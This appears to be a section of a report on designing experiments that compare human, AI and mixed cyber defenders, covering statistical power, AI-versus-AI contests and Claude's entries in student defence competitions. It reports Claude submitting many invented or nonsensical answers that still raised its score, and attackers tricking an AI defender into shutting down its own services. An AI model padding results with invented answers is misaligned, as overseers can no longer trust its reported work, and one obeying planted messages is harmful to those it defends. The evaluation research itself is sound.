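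Practice can maintain a skill only in people who have learned it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who rely on AI agents from the start may never develop the knowledge they need to supervise them. Many of the practitioners in Nath and colleagues' study expected AI to reduce entry-level jobs, where analysts now learn to tell a real attack from a false alarm. The university SOC gave its assistant only to analysts with at least six months' experience, because they would be more likely to notice its mistakes. A company that automates all of its beginners' work will eventually have to hire experienced analysts from elsewhere.

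## How researchers test defenders

Microsoft's phishing trial randomly assigned professional analysts to work with or without AI, but the emails they judged couldn't react to them the way an intruder can. To learn whether people, AI systems or mixed teams stop more intrusions, researchers need to test them against live attackers and check whether the answer depends on who is attacking.

### Nine combinations

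The most informative test would pair each of three kinds of attacker (people, AI systems, and people using AI) with each of the same three kinds of defender, for nine combinations. Suppose human defenders contain 70% of intrusions by people but only 30% of those by automated attackers, while AI defenders contain 50% of each. If a test used both kinds of attacker equally and reported only the average, both kinds of defender would score 50%. Reporting each combination separately would show that human defenders do better than AI defenders against people and worse against automated attackers.

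A lottery should decide which teams get AI and which attackers they face. Every cell also needs the same network, the same security tools and the same budget, counting both wages and computing. The researchers then have to record at least five things:

| Measure | How to record it | What goes wrong otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection time | Start at the attacker's first action, and count a missed intrusion as undetected until the end of the test | A defender who notices only the loudest intruders looks fast |
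| Containment | Check whether the defender cut the attacker off before the goal | A defender gets credit for an alert that came too late |
| Service uptime | Have an independent program test whether each service still does its job | A defender can win by switching everything off |
| False alarms | Simulate ordinary users and count the responses to them | On a network without users, nearly every alert is real |
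| Cost | Add up wages, computing and the damage from outages | A defender with twice the budget looks twice as clever |

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* shows why tests of defenders must measure uptime as well as losses to the attacker. Its 37-machine test included 134 attacks, about 30 for each type of defender, and varied the attacker's priorities, the machines on the network and whether simulated users were present. The automated defender that lost least to the attacker also reduced availability the most. Another version of the same defender disabled fewer machines and had the best overall score.

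### Why a dozen teams are too few

Suppose researchers put a dozen teams in each cell and want to know whether people contain more intrusions than AI systems do. A standard measure of the gap between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, is Cohen's h:

h = 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂)

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, and accept a 5% risk of finding one when there is none. The number of teams they need in each cell is then about

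n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ h² ≈ 15.7 ÷ h²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

| True containment rates | h | Teams needed per cell | Chance that 12 per cell detect the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 60% | 0.20 | 388 | 8% |
| 50% and 70% | 0.41 | 93 | 17% |
| 50% and 80% | 0.64 | 38 | 35% |
| 50% and 90% | 0.93 | 19 | 62% |
| 50% and 95% | 1.12 | 13 | 78% |

An experiment with a dozen teams per cell can reliably detect only very large differences. If people contained 70% of intrusions and machines 50%, the difference would matter to most companies, but the experiment would miss it about five times out of six. The formula also slightly overstates the chance of detecting a difference in groups this small. Testing whether the human advantage changes with the attacker is even harder, because it compares four cells instead of two and needs twice as many teams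 in each to detect a difference of the same size.

With 93 teams in each of the nine cells, the experiment would need 837 matches. People would defend in 558 of them, which at eight to a team requires 4,464 defenders, not counting attackers. CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) reports more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations in that year's exercise. The world's largest exercise would therefore have roughly enough people to run the experiment once, if its organisers set aside its other purposes.

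Researchers can also learn something at lower cost. If the human advantage is about the same against all three kinds of attacker, they can pool the results and compare 36 human teams with 36 AI teams, which is enough to tell 50% from 81%. They can also run the AI defender many more times than they can recruit human teams. With 1,000 AI runs and 12 human teams, they could tell 50% from 86%. More AI runs would hardly help after that, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 12 human teams. If all 1,000 runs use one model, the results also apply only to that model, not to AI defenders in general.

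The best way to reduce the number of people needed is probably to test each human team twice, once with AI and once without, on two different networks and in random order. Strong teams then appear on both sides of the comparison. If teams' two results on a measure such as detection time have a correlation of 0.5, this design needs only a quarter as many people as one that uses separate teams with and without AI.

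### AI systems against each other

Researchers have the most data on matches between AI systems because these are cheap to run. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 attack-and-defence contests on a commercial platform, giving the two teams in each contest identical vulnerable machines. Each team had 15 minutes and two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, one to attack the opponent's machine and one to defend its own. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent knew only the address of its target.

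| Result | Out of 46 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Attacker got in | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and the attacker never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

If patching a flaw counts as success, defenders did significantly better than attackers. Under the two stricter definitions, the two did not differ significantly. Balassone and colleagues rightly conclude that whether AI favours attack or defence depends on what counts as defending. Their conclusion that the results challenge the idea of an AI attacker's advantage is less certain. With samples of this size, the gap between the attackers' 28.3% and the defenders' 15.2% is compatible with anything from a 4-point lead for defenders to a 30-point lead for attackers.

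The 15.2% is also easy to misread, because a company would be quite happy with many of the outcomes counted as failures. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, but in 26 of those cases the defender didn't qualify because it had patched nothing or had interrupted a service.

Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, usually because neither side captured anything. Only three of the 11 wins involved a captured flag. Ties also dominated the 20-minute matches in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), so the models of 2025 may have needed more time. Balassone and colleagues didn't control for how hard each machine was.

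机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, describes a much larger series of matches in CyberArena, built by researchers from the University of California and elsewhere. The researchers ran 466 matches between 12 agents. Each match had three 20-minute rounds with new flags in each round, and patches carried over between rounds. Capturing flags, protecting flags and keeping services working each counted for a third of the score. Each task had its own check of whether the service still worked, so a defender that blocked all traffic lost points.

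CyberArena gives unusually direct evidence of how much an active defender matters. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 had all solved the same 30 tasks when nobody was defending. By the third round of the matches, they captured the flags on those tasks only 52%, 37% and 35% of the time, respectively. Patches can't explain the whole drop, since the agents also had a time limit and their own systems to look after.

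GPT-5.6 Sol, the best defender, stood out for its speed. It installed its first patch after a median of 2.3 minutes, while the other agents' medians ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. In one match, it captured Opus 4.8's flag after 0.7 minutes and patched its own service after 1.2. Opus 4.8 found the same flaw and two variants that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, but held back all three fixes until minute 18.9. This looks like poor judgement about when to act. People usually expect humans to be better at such judgements, but no humans took part.

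Agents that attacked well in CyberArena usually defended well too, with a correlation of 0.85. However, *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in Cisco's Sec-ACE test, one model was best at breaking in while others were better at investigating and repairing. Choosing a defender by its attack score would therefore be risky.

CyberArena's scores are relative, like chess ratings. A model can't reach the top of the scale and stay there, because its opponents improve too, but the scores don't show how any of the agents would do against people. Testing that fairly would require adjusting the budgets. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $17.70 a match, less than one analyst's wage for the same hour, so a match against eight analysts should let it run many copies of itself.

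The agents also used different supporting software, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which makes it hard to separate a model's ability from the quality of its tools. CAIBench found that matching the software to the model changed results in attack-and-defence contests by a factor of up to 2.6, more than most of the differences between models that people argue about.

One simulation comes closer to testing each type of defender against each type of attacker, though it includes only machines. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) compares having no defence with using one of three teams: language models, programs trained by trial and error, or a mix of one language model and four trained programs. Each setup faces several kinds of attacker, including one that focuses on disrupting services. However, the attackers follow fixed rules, so they cannot study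 a defender and adapt to it.

### Claude against student teams

The best public tests of AI defenders against human attackers come from the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, the student contest that Buchler and colleagues studied. Anthropic entered Claude in two rounds in 2025 and values these contests because the attackers adapt, the scenarios are new to everybody and the other entrants provide a human baseline. A volunteer attacker who writes as qweary described the 2026 conditions in *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (2026) and *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026). The fullest press account of the 2026 national final is a New York Times report, which The Star reprinted as *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026).

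| Contest | Claude's place | How its conditions differed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Western qualifier, February 2025 | 10th of 28 | Attackers went after it less aggressively than after the human teams |
| Western final, March 2025 | 6th of 9 | It didn't have to defend physical devices such as cameras |
| Western final, March 2026 | 5th of 9 | No camera, thermal printer or industrial control panel to defend |
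| National final, April 2026 | 7th of 11 | Up to 32 agents, against eight students on each of the other teams |

Dakota State University won the national final. Claude was clearly competitive, but a single placing is weak evidence of precisely how good it was. If Claude had been exactly as good as a typical student team in the final, it would have finished seventh or lower 45% of the time.

The total scores also combine things, such as uptime and business tasks, that a company would want to keep separate. Claude placed fifth in the 2026 regional final, but according to qweary it kept fewer services running than most student teams. Its score came partly from the huge number of answers it submitted to the business tasks that organisers set during the contest, perhaps more than all the other teams combined, although judges rejected over half of them as nonsensical, invented or incomplete.

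Some of the 2025 results depended on the tools as much as the model. In the qualifier, Anthropic's staff accidentally gave Claude an outdated program for running commands. In the regional round, Claude never managed to log in to one server because it showed an animated aquarium to everyone who connected. Text pictures of fish filled the model's working memory, and the automatic summary that replaced them left out that Claude had been trying to log in. Human students would have waited for the animation to end. But an engineer could have fixed the problem in minutes, so this failure probably shouldn't count for much when judging AI defenders.

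### Exercises for professionals

In October 2026, the Russian security company Positive Technologies ran a Standoff exercise closer to the ordinary work of a security operations centre. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* that teams from government, banking, retail and other sectors spent eight hours reconstructing attacks carried out by people and by AI agents, and had to work out which were which. The company's automated system, MaxPatrol O2, investigated alongside them.

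Direct comparisons of human and machine investigators on the same attacks are rare, and this one can't be made because the organisers published neither the system's place in the rankings nor scores comparable with the teams'. The AI attackers also may not have been very strong. In a related test in September, only 33 of 310 agents completed the full practice attack.

The scoring is worth copying, though. Judges considered likely damage to the business as well as whether an investigation was technically correct. They gave more weight to complete evidence when personal data had leaked, and to speed when equipment was disrupted. This is close to measuring the loss L in the definition of human advantage, as long as the organisers choose realistic values.

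NATO's cyber defence centre has brought AI into its offensive exercise, Crossed Swords. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025) describes AI experiments in the 2025 exercise, which had about 240 participants from 40 nations. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the November 2026 exercise in Tallinn added AI agents and technology from OpenAI. A randomised experiment would conflict with the exercise's purpose of training military commanders and specialists, because the organisers would have to withhold AI from some participants who came partly to practise with it.

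### The case for active defenders

RAND, an American research institute, has argued for changing what researchers test. In 2025 it gave novices and more technical people eight hours to solve security puzzles with help from chatbots. Hardly anyone solved the harder puzzles, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same puzzles to Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that contained no real security knowledge.

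Sperisen and colleagues conclude that puzzles and undefended ranges are becoming too easy to be useful for comparing strong attackers. They add that AI may also be helping defenders, which a test of attack alone can't detect. They therefore recommend adding active defenders who can notice and counter an attack. Adiga (2026), in *Establishing System-Level Competitive Leaderboards for Network Security*, similarly argues for an arena in which realistic automated attackers face automated defenders.

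Sperisen and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, which is that such tests cost much more to build and their results depend on how good the defenders are. If an attacker gets past a weak team, researchers don't learn whether it would get past a strong one. An undefended range avoids that problem, which is an advantage for tracking models over time, but it can't show what people add to defence.

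RAND also observed one AI model using progress that a different model had left on a target. Researchers who run many attackers on one range therefore have to restore it completely between runs, or a later attacker may get credit for an earlier one's work.

### Unequal attackers

Even with active defenders, a score means little unless the attackers are comparable. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits a popular simulated test in which defenders lose points for the harm attackers do. One trained defender averaged −187 against the standard attacker, but the same defender's average ranged from about −99 to −1,116 against other attackers. A simpler defender that follows written rules averaged −275 against the attacker that gave the trained one its worst average. Testing only against the standard attacker would not have shown how badly the trained defender could fail.

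Live contests have the same problem. qweary reports that about 30 attackers at the 2026 national final split into groups of two to four, each assigned to one defending team. The Star identifies a pair who attacked the AI team and used Claude Code so heavily that they sometimes left it running while they went for lunch. One of the student teams faced four attackers. Two attackers with many AI agents might do more or less damage than four with fewer agents, so the final ranking can't separate the defenders' skill from the attackers'.

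Attackers also adapt to the kind of defender they face. At the regional final, they sent the AI team a message suggesting that some of its services and files were compromised, and the AI team began shutting services down. Misleading an AI defender is a fair attack, but the student teams faced different tricks.

Automated attackers could let organisers test every team equally without a fixed script like the one in Locked Shields. Researchers can set a fresh copy of the same model against each defender, with the same instructions and budget, and let it adapt as the attack develops. When the attackers are human, the fairest arrangement is to rotate them between teams and, where possible, not tell them whether they are attacking people or machines.

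### Teams that choose AI, and people who already use it

In many contests, including the NeuroGrid contest that Pogorelec covers, teams decide for themselves whether to use AI. Suppose AI makes no difference. Half the teams are strong and contain 70% of intrusions, while the other half are weak and contain 40%. If 80% of the strong teams and 20% of the weak ones choose AI, the teams with AI will contain 64% on average and the teams without it 46%. The 18-point gap comes entirely from which teams chose AI. If weak teams are more likely to choose AI, the bias is reversed and can hide a real benefit.

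At the 2026 regional final, four of eight student attackers used qweary's AI tools and four didn't. The difference in output was "immense" according to qweary, but qweary had built the tools, and the students weren't assigned at random. Students who were new to AI often couldn't redirect the system when it did something unexpected. A fair test of human-AI teams should therefore include enough practice beforehand, or it will measure how well people use an unfamiliar product.

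The human baseline is often weak as well. The New York Times report concludes that AI can't yet match seasoned security professionals, but the human defenders in the national final were all students, and Claude beat four of their ten teams. The students were among the best in the country, and some would probably outperform many working analysts, but the contest can't show this because no working analysts took part.

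Some of the human teams also had help from AI. Anthropic gave each student team at the regional final $100 of Claude credits, so Claude was partly competing against people who were using it. This makes the contest more realistic but the human baseline harder to interpret. A strict test would have to bar people in the human-only groups from using AI. That could make analysts who have used AI every day for a year perform worse than analysts who have never had it.

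### Results that expire

A careful experiment with people can take months to organise, and the models change faster than that. In Irregular's tests of real software, success on the easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol won CyberArena, whose results appeared in early November. A month later, it failed on Zero Energy, while two newer models succeeded, as Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026).

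AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months only three months earlier, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. At the faster rate, if a study is published a year after its tests, the models it describes could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as current models can.

Some findings go out of date faster than others. An experiment that shows people overriding correct verdicts may stay useful for years because people change slowly, but a ranking of people against a particular model goes out of date when the next model comes out.

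Researchers can keep the AI cells up to date by saving the range and rerunning it with each new model. The human cells are harder to update. A team's results against one attacker poorly predict how it would do against another a few months later, and people who have already defended the range know where everything is, so each new attacker requires new human teams. Those teams are the most expensive part of the experiment and take the longest to arrange.
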